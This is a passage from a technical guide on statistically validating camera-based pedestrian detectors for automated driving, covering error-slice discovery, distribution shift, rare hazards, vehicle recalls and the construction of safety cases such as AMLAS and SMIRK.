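Vision-language models embed images and text in the same space, so software can look for a phrase that lies close to a cluster of errors. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) describes two methods, Domino and FACTS, that cluster errors in the embedding space of CLIP, a widely used vision-language model. Domino also assembles a description of each cluster from a fixed collection of phrases. These descriptions can be baffling, such as "a photo of setup by banana". The underlying difficulty is that CLIP's embeddings mix many properties together, so a cluster may not correspond to any one property that matters for the task.

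HiBug2 describes the images first and then looks for errors. A language model that accepts images proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole, and then assigns every image one value for each attribute. The software calculates the network's performance on each slice, meaning the set of images that share a combination of values. Adding an attribute cannot make a slice larger, so once a slice has fewer than ten images, the software skips all combinations that add attributes to it. Finally, it removes slices on which the network does better than on the broader slice that contains them.

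Chen and colleagues ran this on cars and pedestrians in 2,481 KITTI images. They defined an error slice as a slice whose average box overlap was at least 0.2 below the overall average, and considered combinations of three attributes. They found between 2,014 and 4,808 error slices for each of four detectors, and for two of the detectors they found more error slices than images. Many of the slices must therefore overlap heavily, and some of the smallest may be due to chance.

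The worst 10% of slices overlapped by 86% on average between detectors. This suggests that some scenes are hard for any camera-based detector, which is another reason not to rely on one such network to check another.

The evidence on retraining is better for HiBug2 than for HUDD and SAFE, because the researchers measured the effect on images they had not used to find the slices. Fine-tuning a detector on 500 images chosen with HiBug2 raised its mean average precision from 0.651 to 0.683, whereas fine-tuning on 500 random images raised it only to 0.655.

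HiBug2 can also suggest weaknesses that the test set doesn't cover, by replacing one value in a known error slice with a similar one. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) also searches for failures outside the test set, but a person guides the search towards coherent groups of them.

### What a 98.5% discovery rate means

*Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, August 2026) reports that choosing test images by risk nearly tripled the rate of finding critical failures in pedestrian detection. The study used 1,000 front-camera frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset. A language model generated a list of risky kinds of scene, called slices, and an engineer reduced it to six that simple software could recognise. Each slice received a weight based on judgement, and a frame's risk score is the sum of its slices' weights. For example, a frame with small pedestrians (0.15), pedestrians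 close to vehicles (0.23) and a crowd (0.08) scores 0.46.

Hüger then compared three ways of choosing 200 frames.

| Selection | Critical-failure discovery | Share of pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.0% | 95.5% |
| Simple hand-written rules | 35.0% | 94.7% |
| Highest risk scores | 98.5% | 87.3% |

The rise from 34.0% to 98.5% is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because it depends on how the study defines a critical failure. A frame counts only if the detector missed at least one pedestrian and the frame's risk score is above zero. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 had a score of zero, so they could not count however badly the detector performed on them. The expected discovery rate for a random selection was therefore at most about 36.6%, whereas selecting the 200 frames with the highest scores could reach 100%.

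A random sample of 200 frames would contain about 73 with a non-zero score, and the reported 34.0% corresponds to 68 critical failures. So about 93% of the frames that could count as critical failures did, compared with 98.5% in the risk-based selection. Most of the apparent gain therefore comes from how a critical failure is defined. A fairer control would draw 200 frames at random from the 366 with a non-zero score.

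So many of these frames counted because the detector missed about 19 of every 20 pedestrians in the random selection. At that rate, almost any frame with several people in it would contain at least one miss. Hüger used YOLOv8n, the smallest version of a general-purpose detector, and shrank the images before detection.

In the last column of the table, the detector did slightly better on the supposedly risky frames, which seems to contradict the other columns. This is probably because the tags for small pedestrians, crowds and pedestrians near vehicles came from the detector's own output. A frame in which it found nobody could get none of these tags, so it scored zero unless it was dark, blurred or full of glare. The score therefore tends to exclude frames in which the detector missed everyone.

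Hüger acknowledges this coupling and says the discovery rate is a biased measure of performance. The study also recommends reporting how well the test set covers each slice, which is good practice. For example, only 2 of the 1,000 frames were tagged as night scenes, so the results provide almost no evidence about night driving.

### Confirming a slice on fresh data

The company's suspicious slice had 5 misses in 40 encounters. A slice no worse than average would have five or more misses about 0.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems if the software searched 800 combinations of attributes to find the slice, because about three of 800 such slices would look this bad by luck.

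The probability that at least one of m independent slices looks this bad is

adjusted probability = 1 − (1 − p)^m

With p = 0.0037 and m = 800, the result is 95%. Slices overlap in practice, so the true figure would be somewhat lower. Attaoui and colleagues used this formula when testing which parts of their pipelines affected purity. The simpler Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% limit by the number of slices searched, which gives 0.006% here. The slice fails both tests, so it remains a hypothesis.

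Testing the company's statement on new data can be more efficient than applying a stricter limit to the old data. The company writes down the statement and the number of encounters it will label, then draws new encounters that fit the description. If the slice makes up 4% of driving, the pool of 100,000 contains about 4,000 such encounters. The software must select candidates without using the detector's output, for the reason the RISC study illustrates. It can use the clock to identify night and boxes from lidar-based labels to identify people behind vehicles.

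The new encounters should come from different drives and, if possible, different streets. *VOLA* (2026), a study of driving perception, went further and split its simulated training and test data by town.

Suppose the detector misses 14 of 200 new encounters, or 7%. If the true miss rate were 3%, 14 or more misses would occur about 0.3% of the time. The company tested only one hypothesis, so it doesn't need to correct for multiple tests. If it had tested five slices, the significance threshold for each would have been 1%, and this result would still have been significant. The estimated miss rate fell from 12.5% to 7%. Such a drop is typical because a search favours slices in which bad luck has inflated the miss rate. The company should report the 7%, with its 95% interval of roughly 4% to 11%.

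### Testing a fix

Suppose the company then retrains the detector on more partly hidden pedestrians at night. It can't use the original 40 encounters to show that the retraining worked, because they were the reason for it. The 200 confirmation encounters are also unsuitable if engineers studied them while choosing training images or comparing versions. In that case, the company needs another set that it has kept aside, from drives that supplied no training data.

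In an invented example, the old and new detectors run on the same 300 encounters. The old one misses 21 and the new one misses 9. They differ on 18 encounters, with the new detector finding 15 pedestrians that the old one missed and missing 3 that the old one found. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.8% of the time, so the improvement in this slice is probably real.

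Fixing one kind of failure may have made the network worse on other kinds of scene. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier on 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears. Accuracy on that slice rose from 50.0% to 87.5%. It also rose slightly on error slices that shared one of the two attributes, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on those that shared neither.

The company should therefore also compare the two detectors on a random sample of encounters from outside the slice. Suppose that among 1,000 encounters the old detector misses 22 and the new one 28, with 4 old misses fixed and 10 new ones introduced. This difference could easily be chance, since a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur about 18% of the time if the detectors were equally good. But if the difference were real, the new detector would have a higher overall miss rate. Cutting the miss rate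 from 7% to 3% in the slice, which makes up 4% of encounters, lowers the overall rate by 0.16 percentage points, while raising it from 2.2% to 2.8% in the other 96% adds 0.58 points. The company should label more encounters from outside the slice before it releases the new version. If it uses the results to adjust the detector again, it will need a fresh sample for the next test.

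## The limits of evidence drawn from data

A fresh sample can confirm that a retrained detector works better, but only for driving like that in the sample. The company's cars will also drive in other cities and in later years, and they will encounter hazards that nobody has recorded.

### When the test data do not match the road

De Candido distinguishes several ways in which two datasets can differ. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, for example because a fleet moves to a city with darker streets. In a prior probability shift, the frequency of the labels changes, for example because there are more pedestrians. In a concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes, as it would if a developer stopped counting people on electric scooters as pedestrians.

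Engineers can use a two-sample test to check whether two datasets differ. In one version, they train a classifier to tell which dataset a recording came from, then measure its accuracy on recordings held out from training. If the datasets are alike, the accuracy will be close to 50%. With m held-out recordings, chance alone makes the accuracy vary with a standard deviation of 0.5/√m. For 400 recordings that is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 54% is evidence of a shift at the usual 5% level.

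Another version, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares similarities:

MMD² = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If the three averages are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the result is 0.3. The software then shuffles the recordings between the two datasets many times and recalculates the result each time. If the original result is larger than nearly all the results after shuffling, the datasets probably differ.

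De Candido applied both tests to highD, the German motorway trajectories, and NGSIM, a similar dataset from US highways. Both datasets could fit one ODD description, such as daytime highway driving with clear lane markings. Even so, the classifier identified the right dataset 97.25% of the time. When he split either dataset in two, the classifier did no better than chance at telling the halves apart.

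He then trained ten network designs on highD to predict lane changes. Almost all were over 95% accurate on other highD data, but all scored below 35% on NGSIM, where random guessing among the five classes would score 20%. He reports a loss of accuracy of up to 70% in the abstract, but an average loss of 72% in the detailed results. Networks trained on NGSIM lost only 25% on average when tested on highD, but this is weak evidence of robustness because they had far less training data and were not very accurate on NGSIM either.

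These networks process trajectories, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about camera perception. De Candido cites a smaller drop for images. Leading classifiers were about 10% less accurate on a new test set that researchers built by following the procedure behind a popular benchmark.

A two-sample test can't show whether a shift matters. It may flag a difference in building style that has no effect on the detector, and it can miss a small but dangerous difference. Suppose 0.5% of road encounters take place in fog, the test set has none, and the two sets of encounters are otherwise identical. Even the best possible classifier would tell road encounters from test encounters with only 50.25% accuracy, and the company would need about 108,000 held-out encounters for an even chance of detecting the difference.

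### Reweighting the results

The reweighting used earlier for a rainier city can also correct for a test set with too few night encounters. A hypothetical detector, separate from the running example, misses 8% of pedestrians at night and 1% by day.

| | Share at night | Calculation | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 5% | 0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 1% | 1.35% |
| Road | 25% | 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 1% | 2.75% |

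The uncorrected rate is less than half the rate on the road. Night encounters make up 5% of the data but 25% of encounters on the road, so reweighting counts each night encounter five times and each day encounter 0.79 times.

The correction adds no evidence about night-time performance. If the test set has 1,000 encounters, only 50 are at night, and the detector missed four of them. Four misses in 50 are compatible with a night-time miss rate from 2% to 19%. The miss rate on the road could therefore be from about 1.3% to 5.6%, even if the daytime rate were known exactly.

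Reweighting fails where there are no data. If the test set has no fog, the weight for fog is its share on the road divided by zero. The company has to record pedestrians in fog or exclude fog from the ODD, since simulated fog may not affect the detector as real fog does.

### When the logs lack detail

Data from the right roads can still be too coarse for assessing safety. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that count failures without separating false positives from false negatives, using the example of a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes.

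In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the available evidence can justify, such as 90% confidence that the monitor meets its design target. The method then finds the lowest confidence in the monitor that is compatible with those beliefs and the log.

The missing detail makes no difference until the monitor fails. But suppose it fails once after about 900 billion correct classifications. An assessor who takes the type of failure into account then needs about 10 trillion further correct classifications to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignores the type. The first assessor needs more because, on the harshest interpretation, a good monitor would almost never fail in that way. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor would never do so, no amount of further operation can restore that confidence.

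A log that doesn't separate false positives from false negatives can make a cautious method too optimistic. For logs that already exist, Salako and Muhammad suggest calculating the confidence for every possible split of the failures and keeping the lowest. With two failures, the possible splits are two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each.

When the assumption that classifications are independent was relaxed, confidence rose at first but eventually fell towards zero as the failure-free run grew longer, because a very long run may only mean that conditions stayed easy.

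The numbers are so large because the target is strict, about one failure per 10 billion classifications. The study also assumes that somebody has labelled every outcome correctly.

### The long tail of rare hazards

Better logs and weights help with conditions that a car has already recorded. If there are enough kinds of rare hazard, most will be missing from any log. In an invented comparison, two fleets each have one hazardous event per 10,000 km. Each fleet drives 1 million km and then perfectly fixes every kind of hazard it has found.

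| | Few common hazards | Many rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of hazard | 10 | 1,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | Once per 100,000 km | Once per 10 million km |
| Events in the first 1 million km | 100 | 100 |
| Kinds found and fixed | 10 | About 95 |
| Events in the next 1 million km | Almost none | About 90 |

The second fleet has fixed more than nine times as many kinds of hazard as the first but is hardly any safer. The Good-Turing estimate would show the difference, because most of the second fleet's hazards occurred only once, but it could not identify the hazards that remain.

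Recent US recalls look more like the second column. In April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi entered a flooded road. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), the software could slow for standing water without stopping, so the fault was in the response rather than in detection. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past ramp closure signs. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 such incidents. Waymo had already driven at least 56.7 million miles without a human driver.

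NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes another recall, issued because a stopped Zoox vehicle could, under certain rare conditions, start moving without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it. The company in the running example would not have found this problem however many encounters it used, because it tests only whether a moving car detects a pedestrian ahead.

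The best available way to handle the long tail is to restrict where the car drives. Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on the construction-zone problem, and it added weather restrictions after the flood. A restriction like this also covers variants that nobody has thought of, since a car that stays off freeways can't enter any closed section of one. However, restrictions also make the service less useful.

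### When every network misses the same people

The company uses one network to detect pedestrians, another to label them and a third, the encoder, to find unfamiliar scenes. If all three learned from similar recordings, they may fail in the same situations, and then their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

| | Labeller found the person | Labeller missed the person |
|---|---|---|
| Detector found the person | 950 | 20 |
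| Detector missed the person | 10 | 20 |

The detector missed 3.0% of the 1,000 people and the labeller missed 4.0%. If the misses were independent, both networks would miss about 1.2 of the same people (1,000 × 0.03 × 0.04). Both missed 20, which is strong evidence of a shared blind spot. If the encoder places those 20 encounters among empty roads, novelty detection won't find them either.

The check has to use a source outside this group of networks. A thermal camera, a roadside lidar or, in staged encounters, positioning receivers can locate people the car's camera misses.

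Who chooses the test cases also matters. People who have not seen any network's output could draw up a list from crash reports, or from the experience of wheelchair users and road workers. Random sampling is an inefficient way to collect rare cases. If 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, 1,000 random encounters will include about ten wheelchair users, so the company should recruit more of them. The extra cases can reveal that a network tends to miss wheelchair users, but the company must leave these cases out of its overall miss rate or weight them by how common such encounters are.

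### What survives retraining

Once the company retrains its detector, the old results describe a network that it no longer uses. De Candido's experiment shows how much can change. When he fine-tuned his highD networks on NGSIM in the ordinary way, they generally became better on NGSIM than on highD. To limit this forgetting, he changed the loss:

loss = (1 − ζ) × error on the new data + ζ × squared distance between the old and new features

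With ζ close to 1, the networks kept their performance on highD and still improved on NGSIM. A developer can choose the balance between the two datasets, but has to test the new network on both.

Some evidence does not depend on the network's parameters, and the company can keep it.

| Evidence | New network, same camera | New camera or mounting position |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings and human labels | Keep them and run the new network on them | Make new recordings |
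| Miss rates and weak slices | Measure again | Measure again |
| How often cars encounter pedestrians | Keep if the area and driving style are unchanged | Keep on the same condition |
| Coverage measured with a separate encoder | Keep | Check again |
| Coverage measured with the detector's own features | Recalculate | Recalculate |
| Misses shared with the lidar | Measure again | Measure again |

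Betschinske and colleagues describe replaying old recordings through new software as common industry practice. A new camera is a bigger problem than new software because its resolution, its position and even the vibration of the car can affect detection. Old recordings also lose value as traffic changes. If the new detector would have made the car brake earlier, the recorded images no longer match what the car's camera would have captured.

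Salako and Muhammad limit their results on the miss rate to the period between significant software updates or changes of environment. They point to newer models in which some evidence from before a change still counts, for instance if an assessor can justify confidence that the change was an improvement.

Reusing a test set also makes its results less reliable. Suppose the company trains 20 versions that all have a true miss rate of 2.6% and tests each on the same 1,000 encounters. If their errors were unrelated, the best version would have a measured miss rate of about 1.7% by luck. Real versions share many errors, which reduces this effect, but engineers increase it when they study the misses and tune the network to those encounters.

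The usual remedy is a locked test set. Someone outside the development team runs it, records each use, reports only a pass or a fail, and regularly replaces it with new drives. Even with new data, an unacceptable version can pass by chance. If ten unacceptable versions each have a 5% chance of passing a fresh test, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. The company should therefore report its failed attempts along with the successful one.

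### Can anything replace road testing?

Betschinske and colleagues rated ten ways to reduce road testing, using the braking example from ISO 21448 as their baseline, and found that none can fully replace road testing. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement. The car-parts supplier Continental funded the work and would presumably have welcomed a cheaper alternative, which makes the negative finding more credible.

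| Method | How it could save driving | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential testing | The team checks the results as it drives and can stop early | A shorter minimum test would reject most good systems |
| Bayesian statistics | Experience with earlier vehicles counts as evidence | There is no standard way to put a number on that experience |
| Extreme value analysis | The distribution of near misses predicts the rate of crashes | There are no clear rules for choosing a measure of near misses |
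| Difficult routes | Failures appear sooner | Nobody has shown how to convert the results to ordinary driving |
| Replayed recordings | Old drives test a new system | Nobody has published a validated way to adapt them to new sensors |
| Scenario-based testing | Selected scenarios replace distance | There are no accepted thresholds for sufficient coverage |

Some apparent reductions in test distance come from the choice of statistics. If no events occur, a Bayesian test with a flat prior, which favours no rate over another, needs the same distance as an ordinary test. That distance is about three times the average distance between events at the highest tolerable rate. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to very low rates, cuts this to about 1.9 times without any new evidence about the car. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that Bayesian statistics alone do not justify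 a shorter test.

Extreme value analysis is more promising. In earlier studies it gave collision estimates consistent with traffic statistics after much less driving, but the estimates depended heavily on how the researchers measured a near miss.

Betschinske and colleagues expect scenario-based testing to shape the future of validation. They expect validation to still depend partly on road testing, because developers need road data to check that their scenarios cover what happens on the road.

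### Monitoring after release

ISO 21448 requires developers to monitor their systems in service and check whether the estimate of remaining risk made at release was accurate. One tool is an out-of-distribution alarm, which runs novelty detection while the car drives. If a scene looks too unfamiliar, the car can slow down or save the recording for review.

Such an alarm misses failures in scenes that look ordinary. Suppose, using invented figures, that the company's detector misses 2,600 pedestrians in 100,000 encounters. Of these, 500 are in 1,000 unfamiliar scenes and 2,100 are in the 99,000 scenes that look familiar. If the alarm flags 60% of the unfamiliar scenes and 1% of the rest, it flags 1,590 encounters, which contain about 321 of the misses. The other 88% of the misses go unflagged, so people must also review a random sample of the recordings that raised no alarm.

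Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a camera-based driver-assistance system that requires a human to watch the road. A separate function is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades the cameras' view and warn the driver. In March 2026 the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, opened an engineering analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), to examine whether this function failed in service. The agency's preliminary evaluation had covered nine crashes, one of them fatal. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall but is not a finding that the vehicles are defective.

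Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's finding that, in the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before impact. In further crashes that the agency identified from Tesla's responses, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A shared blind spot would produce this pattern, since the visibility warning and vehicle detection depend on the same cameras.

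Tesla later updated the function, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

In Zoox's smoke recall, monitoring led to a quick repair. On 20 June 2026 an empty robotaxi drove into heavy smoke at an active fire scene, braked hard and swerved before stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox told the agency within five days, and on 15 July it installed new software on all affected vehicles in use on public roads. The recall covers 105 vehicles, and nobody was hurt.

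Zoox reviewed its records and concluded that the event behind its smoke-detection recall was the only one of its kind in its fleet. The result of such a review depends on how the company searches. Software that fails to detect smoke can't tag recordings as smoky, so someone has to look for other signs, such as hard braking or calls to remote staff. A small fleet will also record few fires. NHTSA, which receives reports from several companies, has documented multiple cases of robotaxis driving into active emergency scenes, according to The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). A developer that checks only its own logs could therefore mistake a recurring hazard for an isolated event.

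## Building the safety case from the evidence

The company now has miss rates, coverage figures, a list of weak slices and a monitoring plan. UN Regulation 185 requires the company to connect such results in a safety case, and the argument must be clear enough for an assessor to see where it might fail.

### Claims, context and defeaters

A safety case starts with a claim about the product and breaks it into smaller claims until a test result or document can support each one directly. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which uses a different shape for each kind of element.

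| Element | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The detector misses at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrians |
| Strategy (how smaller claims support a larger one) | Parallelogram | Argue separately for day and night |
| Solution (a piece of evidence) | Circle | Results on 1,000 labelled encounters |
| Context (what the words of a claim mean) | Rounded rectangle | City streets, up to 50 km/h |
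| Assumption | Oval marked A | Encounters on different drives are independent |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why 48 metres is the right distance |

A diamond under a goal marks it as still unsupported.

The context can considerably change what a claim covers. The company's weak slice is partly hidden pedestrians at night. If the context limits the claim to "clearly visible" pedestrians, that slice is excluded and the detector seems to improve. The company therefore includes every pedestrian who is at least half visible.

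Another notation connects claims, arguments and evidence. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes a version that also includes defeaters, which are doubts or objections that challenge any of the three. One defeater for the labelled encounters might be "The annotators overlooked people in dark coats." The company can answer it with a label audit, weaken the claim, or leave the objection open for the assessor to see. Defeaters matter because people who write safety cases tend to favour evidence for what they already believe, and this has contributed to severe accidents (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 2024).

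Evidence about a perception network comes in four kinds. Miss rates directly estimate how often the network fails to detect objects. Tests for specific weaknesses, such as poor detection in rain, help an assessor judge how far to trust those rates beyond the test set. Records of data collection and training document what the developer did to prevent weaknesses, and tests of runtime monitors measure how well the car handles those that remain. A good safety case combines all four, because developers can rarely run enough tests to rely on miss rates alone. But the other kinds can't compensate for a miss rate that is plainly too high.

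### The AMLAS method

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Each stage ends with a template argument that the developer fills in.

1. Scope: decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the component must meet.
2. Requirements: translate them into measurable performance and robustness.
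3. Data: specify what makes the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. Learning: train the network, test it internally and record the reasons for each design choice.
5. Verification: have independent people check every requirement, using data the developers have not seen.
6. Deployment: test the component in the whole system, and monitor in service whether the assumptions still hold.

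One of the method's examples is a pedestrian detector meant only for daylight. The car measures the light and hands control back to a human driver when it gets too dark. A car without a driver would need another safe response.

AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as an input and explicitly assumes that the vehicle-level requirements are correct. Its verification argument also includes a claim that the test platform is similar enough to the real one, which the guidance does not develop. A team could therefore complete all six stages with a sound argument for the wrong target, or one based on an unrealistic simulator.

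### KI Absicherung and SMIRK

The German project KI Absicherung aimed to make the safety of AI functions for highly automated driving provable. Its test case was pedestrian detection in single frames from cameras and lidar. Schwalbe, who presented an overview of the field with the project as background, expects developers to show that each method of producing evidence measures the right thing, is known to work and has been applied correctly. This standard is useful because even a precise result is weak support for a claim if the method behind it is unproven.

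A single-frame test case can't show whether misses are scattered or continue through a whole encounter. Schwalbe's 2022 thesis also offers a template for the safety argument, organised around failures of generalisation, robustness and internal logic. She compared the template with existing methods and found gaps in the available evidence. Her own methods fill some of these gaps, but she concludes that others remain.

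Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) give a complete public example of a safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator, and published the code, the data and all 34 documents that the method calls for. The ODD is deliberately simple, limited to rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

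When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly check, rejects detections that don't resemble the training data, so that the car won't brake for a traffic cone. The table shows three of the requirements and the results on the verification images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly check |
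|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets every requirement, but the last row contradicts this. The written requirement allows at most 1% of sequences to contain more than one miss, but the test report uses a limit of 3%. Under the written limit, the system misses too many pedestrians with the anomaly check and has too many false positives without it, so it fails in both cases. An outsider can find this discrepancy only because the project published everything, which is a strong argument for open safety cases.

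The anomaly check also rejected 2,762 images in which the detector had correctly found a pedestrian within 50 metres. About 92% of them showed the only adult man in the verification data, a road worker. The training data contained no road workers, so the check probably treated his clothing as an anomaly. When the check rejects a detection, SMIRK doesn't brake and relies on the human driver. That may be acceptable for driver assistance, but it would be dangerous in the company's car.

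The overall miss rate also obscures a weakness in detecting partly hidden pedestrians. Among 1,031 images of them, the detector missed 16% and the complete system missed 22%, but these images are too few to affect the overall rate much.

Good perception doesn't guarantee a safe outcome. In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK detected the person at the first opportunity every time but still hit two of the pedestrians, who had started only 15 and 20 metres ahead.

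Borg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not analysed how the safety case would transfer to a real vehicle. The simulated scenes contain only scripted objects, so they include far fewer things that could be mistaken for pedestrians than a real road does. The project also removed most of the record of who contributed what, because the industrial partners were worried about liability. In a commercial safety case, an assessor would need that record to check that the testers were independent.

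### The argument for the running example

The company's top claim is that, within the ODD, the detector fails to find a pedestrian in the car's path by the time the car is 48 metres away in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters, at 95% confidence. Five claims support it. The figures are the invented ones from earlier sections.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: the labelled encounters represent driving in the ODD | Random selection from the fleet's recordings, with two annotators per encounter | The fleet has driven in every season and district | Reviewers find many pedestrians in clips that the auto-labeller marked as empty |
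| Coverage: the tests include the conditions that matter | 30 tests for each pair of conditions, and an estimated 0.5% chance that the next clip is of an unseen type | The attributes separate scenes that the detector handles differently | A weak slice that no attribute describes |
| Measured error: the miss rate is within the limit | 26 misses in 1,000 human-labelled encounters, plus 100,000 automatic labels | Encounters are independent and the human labels are correct | An upper confidence bound above 1 in 10,000 |
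| Weak slices: no known kind of scene exceeds its limit | After retraining, 9 misses in 300 night encounters with partly hidden pedestrians | Retraining did no harm elsewhere | A fresh sample that exceeds the limit, inside or outside the slice |
| Monitoring: the company will learn of misses after release | An alarm for unfamiliar scenes, plus random review | Cars save clips whether or not the detector found anyone | A crash report reveals a miss that no saved clip contains |

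The argument fails at the claim about measured error. The estimate is 2.6% ± 0.6 percentage points, so even the lower end of the interval is 200 times the limit. The claim about weak slices also fails, because 9 misses in 300 is 3%. The table also mixes two versions of the network, since the 26 misses came from the old detector and the 9 from the retrained one. Good scores on data or coverage can't compensate for these problems.

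The company could instead argue that a lidar finds the people its camera misses, but measuring how often both miss the same person would take about 30,000 encounters, as many as testing the original claim directly.

A more modest claim might be enough to justify test drives with a trained safety driver. The safety case would then need evidence that the driver stays attentive, which the safety driver in Tempe did not.

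The company should also look for defeaters that its own engineers haven't considered. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) is a useful starting point. It covers five limitations of perception networks: poor generalisation, heavy computing demands, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. It considers both accidental hazards and deliberate attacks for each limitation, and rates the security risk as high in every scenario involving generalisation or robustness.

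In one scenario, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network's output show an empty road. A random sample of ordinary traffic would be very unlikely to include such an attack, so none of the company's five claims covers it. Pavlitska and her co-authors acknowledge that they assigned the risk levels by their own judgement rather than from incident data. Their analysis is therefore more useful as a source of objections than as an estimate of how often these failures occur.

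### When results share an assumption

Suppose the company has four favourable results: a low miss rate, good coverage, no weak slices and no problems in monitoring. All four depend on labels from the same lidar software. An assessor who starts undecided might assume that a safe detector always produces a favourable result and an unsafe one does so a third of the time. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

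If the results were independent, an unsafe detector would produce all four only once in 81 times, and the odds that the detector is safe would rise to 81 to 1.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the lidar software misses the same people as the detector, and that in this case even an unsafe detector gets four favourable results. The probability of four favourable results from an unsafe detector is then

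0.2 + 0.8 × 1/81 ≈ 0.21

The odds fall to just under 5 to 1. Another hundred favourable results based on the same labels could not raise the odds above 5 to 1, because wrong labels would invalidate all of those results.

Testing the assumption is much more useful. If people reviewed clips that the lidar software had marked as empty, and this reduced the chance of a shared blind spot to 2%, the odds would rise to about 31 to 1 without any further test of the detector. SMIRK's safety case has a similar dependence, because all its test results rely on one simulator.

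### The dispute over numerical confidence

Researchers disagree about whether to quantify confidence in a whole safety case. Several methods assign a probability or degree of belief to each piece of evidence and calculate a value for the top claim. Some use Bayesian networks, while others keep disbelief separate from uncertainty so that missing evidence doesn't count as evidence of danger. Diemert and colleagues note that Herd and colleagues applied one such method to part of an argument about vehicle perception.

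The case for expressing confidence as a number is that people then have to state their doubts and can more easily compare two versions of an argument. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a more rigorous kind of safety case, ties confidence to the number and severity of the defeaters that the developer has considered and dealt with. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adopts this framework, partly because Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed it, respond to the main criticisms of numerical methods. They calculate probabilities only for arguments that reviewers have already judged valid and sound, and they do so conservatively.

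The best-known critics, Graydon and Holloway, tried to reproduce published examples of these methods. Diemert and colleagues report that the pair had little success or got implausible results, and concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. Diemert and colleagues also interviewed 19 people who work on real safety cases. Most preferred qualitative methods such as peer review, defeaters and checklists, and had concerns about numerical ones. The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, so the study is better evidence of what some practitioners trust than of which methods work.

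A calculation supports the critics. If the company is 95% confident in each of its five claims and treats them as independent, its confidence in all five is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If it splits each claim in two and is 95% confident in each part, the result falls to 60%, although the evidence is the same. If the five original claims are not independent, its confidence in all five could be as low as 75%.

Even Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the absolute values for higher-level claims mean little and should serve only for comparison. The critics therefore have the better case on release decisions. The company should give a confidence level for its miss rate, because that rate comes from a defined sample, but it shouldn't present a single percentage for the whole safety case. It can still compare such values to find the weakest part of its argument.

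### What an assessor should ask

An assessor doesn't need to repeat every test. The questions below focus on where a perception argument is most likely to fail, and any answer in the right-hand column should stop the release.

| Question | Answer that should stop the release |
|---|---|
| Which pedestrians does the claim cover, and what counts as a miss? | The definition leaves out people the car will meet, or the company changed it after seeing the results |
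| Is the upper confidence bound below the limit? | Only the best estimate is below it |
| Did every test apply the limit in the written requirement? | A test used a looser limit without a recorded reason |
| Which version of the network produced each result? | Key results come from a version that the company won't release |
| Which conditions in the ODD have no real tests? | The car can't reliably recognise and avoid them |
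| What is the miss rate in the worst confirmed slice? | It exceeds the limit for that slice, and the slice is still in the ODD |
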